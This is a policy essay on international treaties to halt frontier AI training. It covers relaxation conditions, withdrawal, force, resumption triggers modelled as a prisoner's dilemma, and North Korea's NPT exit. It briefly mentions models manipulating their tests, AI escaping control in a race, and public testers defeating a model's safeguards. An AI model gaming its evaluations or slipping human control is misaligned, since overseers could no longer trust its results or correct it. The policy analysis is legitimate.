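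But their own account makes a safety condition hard to satisfy. They expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced capabilities, where people could not recover from a failure. If so, years of success with permitted models might not show that the same methods would work on more powerful ones. Members might never get the evidence they were waiting for, or might accept evidence that turned out to be irrelevant.

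Finke compares possible relaxation conditions on four measures:

- Accuracy is how well the condition reflects a real fall in risk, even if companies try to satisfy it cheaply or opponents try to block it.
- Verifiability is how easily members can agree that someone has met the condition.
- Sovereignty is how much freedom the condition leaves each state.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have succeeded in earlier agreements.

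He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings are qualitative judgments:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
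| Expiry after a set time | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Exit for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only condition Finke rates high on accuracy, which supports the MIRI approach. But he finds no treaty in his survey that names specific conditions for ending the whole agreement, so drafters would have little to copy.

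Measuring preparedness would be difficult. Finke suggests that a council of experts could estimate the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the halt. But governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent letting outsiders decide. A council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements, though many developers think such proofs are unattainable.

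Finke also considers a practical test of whether people can make a model produce harmful output. In the research he cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours testing a system, and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. Members who had relaxed a halt because of the first result would have acted too soon.

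The other conditions are easier to check but also easier to exploit. A government or group that wanted to prolong the halt could stage AI incidents. A few years without incidents under restrictions would be weak evidence that AI would be safe without the restrictions. If relaxing the halt required a particular country to join a global project, that country could keep the halt in force by refusing.

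Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would draw up the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place if the United States and China disagree, but under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Because they could leave this way, governments might find a five-year commitment much easier to sign.

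Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, goes further than MIRI. Finke cites him for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI capability, which implies an agreement with no relaxation condition. Members would have no condition to check, which would make this part of the agreement easy to verify, but states would keep little sovereignty. The agreement could still end if every member consented. Finke's table rates the precedent for such an agreement as medium, while his text calls it low.

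### Whether a treaty can bind a state that has left

An obvious legal objection to such a bar is that, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Once its withdrawal took effect, the departing state would be outside the treaty and would argue that it was free to resume training.

The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem through its timing. The duties to disarm apply during the notice period, when the agreement still binds the departing state, so a state that complies will have few chips left by the time it can invoke Article 34. The state also consented to these terms when it joined, and the convention's rule that withdrawal ends a state's duties applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise.

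The draft does not clearly keep the training ban in force after a state withdraws. Article XV would leave a former member unable to train and exposed to force if it tried, but it contains no express promise not to train. According to the accompanying notes, departing states "forgo the right to AI infrastructure" in the eyes of all parties, but this describes how the other parties would see them more than what the law would require. Drafters could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the ban past withdrawal, much as some lawyers have proposed for nuclear safeguards. The added sentence could not bind a state that had never joined.

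The legal basis for force is more doubtful. Article XII of the draft cites the right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that this may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Some governments and lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later.

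The closest precedent also counts against the draft. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defense against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

States arguably accept protective actions against themselves when they join the agreement, but a state that left could reply that its consent ended with its membership. Members can't consent on behalf of outsiders, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under other treaties. The Security Council could authorize force, as Scher and colleagues point out, but the United States and China could each veto a resolution.

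The drafters also reply that states will protect their own security regardless of precedent, and that no agreement can stop a government from taking action it considers necessary. This may be a good prediction of how governments would behave, but it does little to show that they would be acting lawfully.

### Whether the United States and China would accept these terms

The two countries whose membership matters most would also give up the most by leaving. To join, each would have to accept that withdrawing later meant surrendering its large data centers and advanced chipmaking equipment while a rival kept its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A rule that took this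 hardware from any country that left would probably make that fear worse.

Finke warns that a member is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, especially if the other members can't shut down its chips. Under Article XV, a government that wanted to resume development could give notice and lose its data centers, or keep them and train in secret. The article might therefore discourage lawful withdrawal more than it discourages training.

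Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China would control the Executive Council, receive all the information the Technical Body collects and run their own verification. Membership would also bring access to AI chips, though countries that make their own need this least. Non-members that tried to build up a supply of chips would risk protective actions. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path in which the two governments would first share information and give notice of large training runs, and accept binding limits only later.

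Scher and colleagues mainly reply that governments do not yet take the danger seriously enough to agree to a halt. They judged this true of both the US and Chinese governments as of mid-2025, but they believe that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would find the political will. This is plausible for the leaders who sign, but barriers to exit matter most if a later government is less worried, and that government would control the chips and the army.

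Fithian told Nautilus that forcing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching one with its agreement. He and his colleagues assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused.

Even some committed supporters of a halt would resume development if that assumption failed. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, lists the MIRI draft among the agreements he would like to see. He thinks the United States should pause first and try very hard to reach a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He is writing about a failed negotiation, but a remaining member would face much the same choice if China left a halt and refused to give up its chips. Under the MIRI draft,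 that member would have to rely on sanctions and, in the end, force against a nuclear power.

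## The case for resumption triggers agreed in advance

If China left a halt and started training, a resumption trigger would give the United States a response short of force. Once members had verified a Chinese training run above the agreed threshold, each could train up to a stated level without leaving the agreement.

Under a resumption trigger agreed in advance, each member gives up frontier training only for as long as its rivals do. A government can explain that to its legislature and its generals, and a rival that considers cheating knows that doing so will release the others from the halt. A member can resume training without claiming that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. A trigger can also cover a training run by a non-member, which the Vienna Convention's rules on breach do not.

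### Proposals for conditional limits

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues for conditional limits. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that restraint is rational for either the U.S. or China only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Because the two countries disagree about privacy, censorship and military use, she would have them agree only on preventing catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves.

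They would then agree on warning signs. Wagman's examples include rapid growth in AI research done by AI on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability developing faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified steps. She considers this more realistic than a permanent global speed limit.

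Wagman's warning signs are triggers for slowing down, while a resumption trigger would use the same technique for the opposite purpose. A government that wants to resume needs evidence about a rival and has a motive to exaggerate it, whereas one that should slow down has a motive to dismiss the evidence it has about its own models. Most of Wagman's signs are also visible mainly from inside a company, so a government watching a foreign rival might have little except computing use to go on.

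In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he wants to slow AI development, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work while keeping the American lead. He would start with independent evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democratic countries coordinate, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

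He describes four levels of global agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Governments might next agree to test models before release, and then to set a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. The hardest would be a "full pacing, or even 'pause,'" that would substantially limit the overall rate of development.

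Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he supports restrictions on chip exports to prevent it. American restraint would therefore depend on a condition that is hardly reciprocal, because China would have to accept slower development while remaining behind.

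His position in November was similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation but still rejects a pause. One principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). In effect, Anthropic has set its own condition for ending the delay and will judge for itself whether it has met that condition.

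Amodei has not made clear whether he would support a halt that bound everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say so if he believes an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if all those parties were included.

Other proposals address when to slow down. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to shift resources toward safer work. The full report from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, adds that the US government should use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.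 It does not propose that either country's limits depend on the other's conduct. An earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

The closest existing rule to a resumption trigger is OpenAI's. Its safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. That rule would not free treaty members to train because a rival had done so. The argument for such a treaty clause therefore rests mainly on deterrence theory.

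### How a trigger would deter cheating

Suppose two states have agreed to a halt, and each receives a monthly score that depends on what both do. The scores below are illustrative.

| | The other state halts | The other state trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A state that halts gets** | 3 | 0 |
| **A state that trains gets** | 5 | 1 |

Mutual training scores only 1 because neither state gains a lead and both run the risks of a race. In any single month, each state does better by training, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other trains. Both would therefore train and get 1, although both would get 3 if they halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But if the states face the same choice every month, cheating now can leave a state worse off later.

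With a resumption trigger, a state that starts training in secret gets 5 points a month until the other state responds. The response lag is k months, the time the other state needs to detect the training, establish that the trigger has been met and start training itself. Both then train indefinitely and get 1 point a month each. Compared with the halt, the cheater gains 2 points a month for k months and loses 2 points a month after that.

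Whether cheating benefits the cheater depends on how much it cares about the future. Let d be the weight it gives to next month relative to this one. A point in k months is then worth d^k points now. If d is 0.9, a point next month is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in two months is worth 0.81.

Adding up all future months with these weights, a permanent halt is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) before the response and d^k/(1 − d) afterward. Multiplying everything by (1 − d) leaves a simple test. Cheating doesn't pay if

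3 ≥ 5(1 − d^k) + d^k

which simplifies to d^k ≥ 0.5. In general, if T is the score for training alone, R for a mutual halt and P for mutual training, the condition is d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the cheater's monthly gain before the response, and the denominator is how far its score falls when the response comes. With these scores, a trigger deters cheating if the first month of the response matters to the cheater at least half as much as the present month.

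| Response lag (k) | Lowest d at which cheating doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 |
| 4 months | 0.84 |
| 12 months | 0.94 |

Whether d meets these thresholds depends on how much a government discounts the future and on the chance that the contest will end for some unrelated reason, such as a change of government. A government that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would have a d of about 0.996 from discounting alone, and even a response ten years late would deter it. When the chance of an unrelated ending is included, deterrence fails once that chance exceeds about 16 percent a month with a lag of four months, or about 6 percent a month with a lag of twelve.

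Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and the response harsh enough, that compliance is rational. In the model, better detection shortens k and a harsher response lowers P. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, doubts that detection is possible at all. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, a trigger deters nobody, because the response may never come.

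The response also has to last. If members resumed training only for as long as the cheater had trained alone, the cheater would gain 2 points a month and later lose 2 points a month over an equal period. It would still benefit overall, because the gains arrive first. A permanent response deters cheating better but makes mistakes very damaging. With a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly declaring the trigger met, the halt would have about a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years.

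### When the response would come too late

The model assumes that the cheater's score eventually falls from 5 to 1. It might never fall if a few months of training alone gave the cheater a lead that nobody could reverse. *Counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, as one sufficient for "complete world domination". A rival that could gain such an advantage within the response lag would escape the penalty, so no trigger would deter it.

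A trigger can fail to deter cheating even if the cheater's lead is far from certain to become decisive before the response. Let q be the chance that it does, in which case the cheater keeps getting 5 a month. The condition then becomes d^k ≥ 0.5/(1 − q). If q is one-quarter and the lag is four months, d must be at least 0.90 instead of 0.84. If q is one-half, no d below 1 is high enough. A state that expected to dominate the world would presumably value that at more than 5 a month, so the trigger would fail at a lower q.

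In earlier work on AI races, the race has an end point. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race as a repeated game with a set number of development rounds. A player that skips safety precautions saves resources and moves faster, but the other player may find out. If the unsafe player moves twice as fast as a safe opponent, it finishes in half the rounds and takes the whole prize. In such a race, a response has to come before the faster player finishes, however patient both players are.

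It is uncertain how quickly a real lead would become decisive. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and a four-month response lag would be almost three times as long. But a lead of six to twelve months has not allowed the United States to dominate China so far. The same lead might be worth far more if AI systems could build their successors without human help, which Amodei thinks may be possible soon.

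### Whether to match a rival or stop it

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that its developer would also be most likely to lose control of it in that case. If they are right, a resumption trigger is least likely to deter a rival when resuming development to match that rival would be most dangerous.

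The scores in the model can represent this danger. The threat to resume is believable because a member facing a rival that trains gets 1 by training too and 0 by holding back. Suppose instead that a second project made human extinction much more likely, so that mutual training scored −10. The threat would no longer be believable, because the rival would know that the member would get −10 by responding and 0 by holding back. The formula doesn't account for this loss of credibility, so it would make deterrence look easier, with d needing to be only about 0.60 for a four-month lag.

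Supporters of triggers and supporters of the MIRI draft disagree mainly about whether losing to a rival is worse than the added risk of a second project. If it is, members should match the rival. If superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, as the MIRI draft's supporters fear, members should try to stop the rival instead. A rival that shared this fear would not need deterring, so the hardest case is a rival that thinks it can build superintelligence safely when the members think it can't.

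*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, the model assumes a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. That figure comes from expert surveys and carries considerable uncertainty. The model expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

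In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, where chance plays a small part, the preprint's formulas imply that a state should join a rival's pause if the harm from losing control would be at least 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. It should pause even while its rival races if the harm would be at least 8.9 times that benefit. Between those figures, each state prefers to match the other's choice to pause or race. A resumption trigger suits this middle range because it turns that preference into a rule.

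Below 1.6, both states would race unless they feared a later response, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Above 8.9, a government that followed the model would not use the trigger even after its rival had started training.

In the model, a government that pauses while an equal rival races has an 18 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the chance of catastrophe is about 12 percent. If it races too, those chances rise to 50 percent and 15 percent. Some governments would surely accept three more percentage points of catastrophe risk for a much better chance of winning, while others would consider that trade insane.

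These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the model's uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a trigger makes sense over a much narrower range. The model also assumes that the race ends as soon as one state wins, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system. Two independent projects with a 15 percent risk each would have a combined risk of about 28 percent, which strengthens the case against matching.

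The model also differs from an AI halt in other ways. A state that pauses can still win, so its pause resembles very careful development. The states choose only once, which rules out a delayed response, and neither can stop the other by force. The model can therefore suggest when matching is a mistake, but it can't show that prevention would work.

Differences in capability complicate the bargain further. In the model, a larger gap makes the leading state more willing to pause and the lagging state less willing. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, public policy professional Aditya Sinha applies this to Amodei's first essay. He argues that a lagging state will stop racing when it fears catastrophe more, and that restricting its chips won't have the same effect. The formulas support his argument, since fewer chips would widen the gap. For a trigger, this means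 the lagging state may need much more persuading than the leader, even if both would face the same response.

American officials talk as though losing the AI race would be the worst outcome. Sinha quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Governments with these views would be more likely to match a rival than to hold back.

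Anthony Aguirre makes the opposite case in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He argues that AI becomes harder to control as its power grows, especially when developers are racing, so the AI itself may win. Even a state that succeeded would have to stop its rivals from building the same thing. A state that matches a rival may therefore still have to stop the rival's project, but with far more dangerous systems on both sides.

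Katzke and Futerman expect that states would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat requiring military intervention, which could lead to war between great powers. They favor mutual restraint and see a lack of trust as the obstacle. A resumption trigger could help by assuring each government that its restraint would end if the other's did.

Whether a member should resume training may also depend on what the rival is training. Existing models above the MIRI draft's ceiling have not caused a global catastrophe, so a member that matched a rival's new model of similar ability would probably add little danger. But matching a rival that was close to superintelligence could be fatal. Drafters could therefore allow resumption in the first case and rely on preventing the rival's training in the second. Members would still need to ensure that a series of small responses did not bring them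 close to superintelligence.

### The cost of staying ready

A trigger deters cheating only if members can resume training soon after it is met. Suppose a member takes two months to detect a violation and agree on a response. If its staff and chips are ready, it might start training two months after that, so the cheater trains alone for four months. If it has to rebuild its teams and needs ten months to start, the cheater trains alone for twelve months.

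Hardware would be the easier part to keep ready, since members of a halt like the one MIRI proposes would still have their data centers. If a rival moved on to training runs as large as GPT-6 Astra's, keeping pace would take over $3 billion worth of chips at 2025 prices, but the United States and China would probably have that many in service anyway.

Skilled people would be harder to keep ready. Engineers learn to manage large training runs mostly by doing them, and a halt lasting decades would outlast many careers. A government could keep a team in practice with smaller, legal runs, but preparing the team further would require more research into efficient training, which the MIRI draft restricts.

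Recent company pauses provide little guidance because they were too short for teams to disperse. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks and that Anthropic has planned a delay of at least six weeks. Rodriguez argues that even during such pauses, a company can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals. A government that wanted to stay ready to resume would have to pay people to remain available for work they might never be allowed to do.

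Readiness also makes other members nervous. A state that can respond to a violation within two months could commit one just as quickly, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was preparing to do. If each side improved its readiness because the other had, both could end up weeks away from frontier training, with little time to check whether a reported violation was real. The halt would still be legally in force but would provide much less safety.

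The hardwired pause would reduce this danger, because honest members and cheaters would both need new chips before they could train. If members detected a cheater trying to get these chips, they could start preparing before the forbidden training began, so their response lag could still be short. This would probably require an earlier trigger that let members prepare once a rival began producing training-capable chips, but kept the ban on training until the rival crossed the limit.

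## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and whether others could contest it

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It did so twice, in 1993 and 2003, each time during a dispute over whether it was secretly breaking the treaty. Article X required it to give its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but the other parties neither stopped the withdrawal nor agreed on whether it was lawful.

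### The first notice and the deal that followed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 without much enthusiasm. According to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003), the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance that North Korea wanted. The treaty required North Korea to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but North Korea and the IAEA did not conclude the necessary safeguards agreement until 1992.

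Evidence from the Yongbyon nuclear complex soon suggested to the inspectors that North Korea had separated more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it had reported. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of two more sites there. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

According to Bunn and Timerbaev's *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), North Korea gave two reasons for withdrawing. It considered Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, a threat, and it said the IAEA's inspectors were not impartial. It claimed that the inspectors were acting on intelligence the United States had fabricated.

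The IAEA referred the dispute to the Security Council in April. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that most Council members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China would not agree. In May the Council passed Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to permit inspections but did not require it to. North Korea still refused. In June it began direct talks with the United States and suspended its notice of withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

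The inspection dispute continued, and by mid-1994 the United States was preparing for a possible attack on Yongbyon. Former President Jimmy Carter then met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, and reported that he was willing to negotiate. (Bunn's articles place this crisis before the suspension, but Carter's visit came a year after it. North Korea had suspended its notice in return for talks, before the threat of an attack became acute.)

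The resulting Agreed Framework of October 1994 committed North Korea to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production, come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement and remain in the NPT. In return, the United States promised heavy fuel oil, two light-water power reactors, normal relations and formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons.

### The second notice

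The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, but the United States was slow to deliver what it had promised. In late 2001 an American policy review named North Korea as a possible nuclear target, which IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* counts as a violation of the Agreed Framework. President George W. Bush placed North Korea in his "axis of evil" in January 2002. That October, American officials reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted this.

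The United States suspended the fuel shipments. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it was restarting the frozen facilities (Kerr, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). It expelled the inspectors on 31 December, and the IAEA demanded their return on 6 January 2003. Four days later, North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day.

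In its letter to the other parties, North Korea complained about the "axis of evil" speech and the American policy of pre-emptive strikes, and accused the United States of threatening it with a blockade. It denied any intention of making nuclear weapons and promised that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would be peaceful, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003). North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The New Indian Express' *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported in May 2026 that the country had conducted six tests and probably had dozens of warheads.

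### Whether one day's notice was enough

North Korea argued that it owed only one day's notice in 2003 because it had let 89 days pass in 1993 before suspending its first withdrawal notice. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, reject this argument because the old notice had been ineffective for ten years.

They also point out that the argument limits the reasons North Korea can rely on. If it left under the 1993 notice, it has to justify its exit with a military exercise and a quarrel with inspectors, both from a decade earlier. If it left under the 2003 letter, it can cite the American threats, but it had to wait three months.

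The American law professor Frederic Kirgis was less sure that the missing notice mattered. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Kirgis (2003) reads the requirement as a promise to give three months' notice, and a state might break that promise and still leave the treaty. On that reading, North Korea left immediately, and in theory it owed reparation to any state that could show that the lack of warning had harmed it. Most observers took the simpler view that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the letter.

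The exact date of withdrawal soon stopped mattering in North Korea's case, but it could matter a great deal in a halt. Suppose a member of the MIRI agreement gave notice, then suspended it on the last day of the twelve months. If North Korea's argument were sound, that member could remain one day from lawful exit for decades, and every other member would have an incentive to do the same. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but does not mention suspending one, so drafters should add that any notice a state suspends or revokes lapses completely.

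### Whether the reasons qualified

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that neither of the 1993 reasons met the standard in Article X. American and South Korean forces had held such exercises many times. The exercises did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991. Bunn and Timerbaev also deny that the inspectors' alleged bias related to the subject matter of the treaty. This is their weakest point, since the NPT itself requires inspections. A better objection is that even if the inspectors were biased, their bias would hardly jeopardize a country's supreme interests.

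The reasons in the 2003 letter were stronger, since fear of a nuclear attack is perhaps the most natural reason for a state to reconsider its promise not to build nuclear weapons. But North Korea had already announced that it was restarting its reactor and had expelled the inspectors, so the letter looked more like a justification for an earlier decision.

Kirgis argues that the truth of North Korea's claims about American policy doesn't matter, because Article X is self-judging. Customary law may require a withdrawing state to decide in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for judging whether it did.

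The treaty's negotiating history suggests a narrower right. Egypt argued that withdrawal should "not be a matter of absolute discretionary power". Brazil wanted to add more grounds for leaving but found little support. Brazil also objected to the duty to notify the Security Council, and the Soviet representative replied that the treaty's effectiveness was bound to be related to the Council's powers.

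*The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) concludes from this exchange that the negotiators meant the Council to examine each withdrawal and to delay or prevent any that threatened peace. The Council has that power, but it comes from the UN Charter. By 2005 even the United States was claiming a "sovereign right" to withdraw, apparently for any reason. Bunn and Timerbaev consider this claim inconsistent with the position the United States took when it negotiated the treaty.

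### Whether a state in breach may leave

North Korea gave both of its withdrawal notices after others had found evidence that it was violating the treaty. In 2004 Germany proposed that the parties agree to bar a state from withdrawing while it is in breach of the NPT or accused of being in breach. Article X contains no such restriction.

Under a halt, a rule that blocked withdrawal on the basis of allegations alone would be easy to abuse. A government could accuse a rival of secret training and so prevent it from leaving lawfully, perhaps just when the rival needed to respond to a real threat. Requiring a finding by the inspectors would be fairer, but a violator could try to expel them before they reached one.

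A state that is already breaking a treaty will probably not obey a rule against leaving it. The rule would still have some legal value, because the other parties could keep using the Vienna Convention's remedies for breach if the violator remained a party.

France proposed, more modestly, that a departing state should remain responsible for violations it committed as a member. The Vienna Convention already implies this, but an explicit clause would still help because it would prevent a state from claiming that withdrawal had ended its responsibility.

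### The Council's silence and the missing name plate

The Security Council had the full three months' notice in 2003, counting from North Korea's January letter. The IAEA's board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Council on 12 February, but the Council did not meet on the matter until 9 April, the day before the withdrawal took effect. Its members "expressed their concern" and took no other action. China had blocked a critical statement the day before the meeting, arguing that it would complicate diplomacy.

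Du Preez and Potter give several reasons for the weak response. China and Russia opposed the Council's involvement, and the war in Iraq had divided its members. North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The United States helped put the subject on the agenda but did not press for action.

Ahlström concludes in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* that North Korea suffered no negative consequences for leaving and that the duty to explain its withdrawal did not moderate its conduct. The Security Council imposed sanctions between 2006 and 2017, but in response to later provocations, beginning with North Korea's first nuclear test. This is a discouraging precedent for a halt, because a state that had trained a dangerous model might already have the advantage it wanted by the time the Council acted.

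The other parties have also avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member. At review conferences, held every five years to assess the treaty, officials kept its name plate behind the chair's desk. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* explains that displaying the plate would have implied that North Korea was still a party, and discarding it would have implied that the withdrawal was valid. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, a report on the 2026 conference, states that the other parties do not recognize the withdrawal as legally valid, but the handling of the name plate suggests that they have never formally agreed on this.

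The ambiguity about North Korea's status lets governments insist that it should disarm without rewarding it for leaving, and causes them few practical problems. But members of a halt agreement would need to know quickly whether a state had left, because they would have to decide whether to keep supplying it with chips and whether its next training run was a breach that released them from their own limits. The agreement could avoid this problem by naming an official to certify the date a withdrawal takes effect.

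### What North Korea took with it

When North Korea left the NPT, it had a working reactor, spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium, and people who knew how to extract it. The Agreed Framework had frozen the reactor but left it standing. North Korea's safeguards agreement remained in force only while it was a party to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal would also have ended the inspectors' right to be in the country.

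Several governments wanted to stop any state that left in future from using what it had acquired as a member. In 2004 France proposed that such a state should return nuclear materials, facilities and technology to their suppliers. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called for departing states to return or eliminate nuclear material acquired under the treaty, and for nuclear cooperation with them to end.

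North Korea might not have lost much under these proposals. Bunn and Rhinelander note that Soviet assistance had begun in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the NPT. North Korea copied the reactor that produced its plutonium from a public British design, and probably mined most of the uranium itself.

Other proposals would leave the equipment in place but keep it under inspection. Germany wanted safeguards to continue permanently on all equipment, technology and know-how that a state had obtained through NPT membership. A group of experts organized by Stanford and Princeton wanted safeguards to cover all nuclear materials and facilities the state had when it withdrew. That would have included the Yongbyon reactor, though inspectors would still have needed North Korea to let them in.

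A halt would face the same problem with homemade equipment and knowledge. Members could demand the return of imported chips, but that would have little effect on a country that made its own. The MIRI draft's dismantling duty is broader because it applies to every large cluster, whoever built it. Even so, a departing state could keep copies of its trained models and whatever its researchers had learned about training during the halt.

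A member that withdrew from a halt with its data centers intact would also need less time than North Korea did, because it could begin a large training run the same day. North Korea's first nuclear test came more than three years after its exit, which gave other governments time for several rounds of talks.

### Automatic review of withdrawals

Other proposals would make the Security Council respond to every notice of withdrawal. ElBaradei suggested that a notice should automatically prompt a review. A panel of former ministers and heads of government appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended immediately verifying whether the departing state had complied with the treaty, on the Council's orders if necessary. Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Council to announce in advance that it would examine each withdrawal and decide whether it threatened international peace.

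Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left, developed the most detailed plan. He accepted that the parties could not abolish the right to withdraw. In a 2020 paper that Ford summarizes, he asked the Council to adopt a binding resolution that would apply to any state:

- If the IAEA found a state in breach of its safeguards, inspectors would gain wider powers there.
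- Sensitive facilities in a departing state would stay under safeguards that it could not end.
- A departing state could not use material or facilities that had been under safeguards to make weapons.
- The Council would treat any announcement of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, which would prepare the way for binding measures.

He also offered a milder version of the last point, which would cover only states that the IAEA had already found in violation. He wanted the main nuclear exporters to require irreversible safeguards before they supplied anything.

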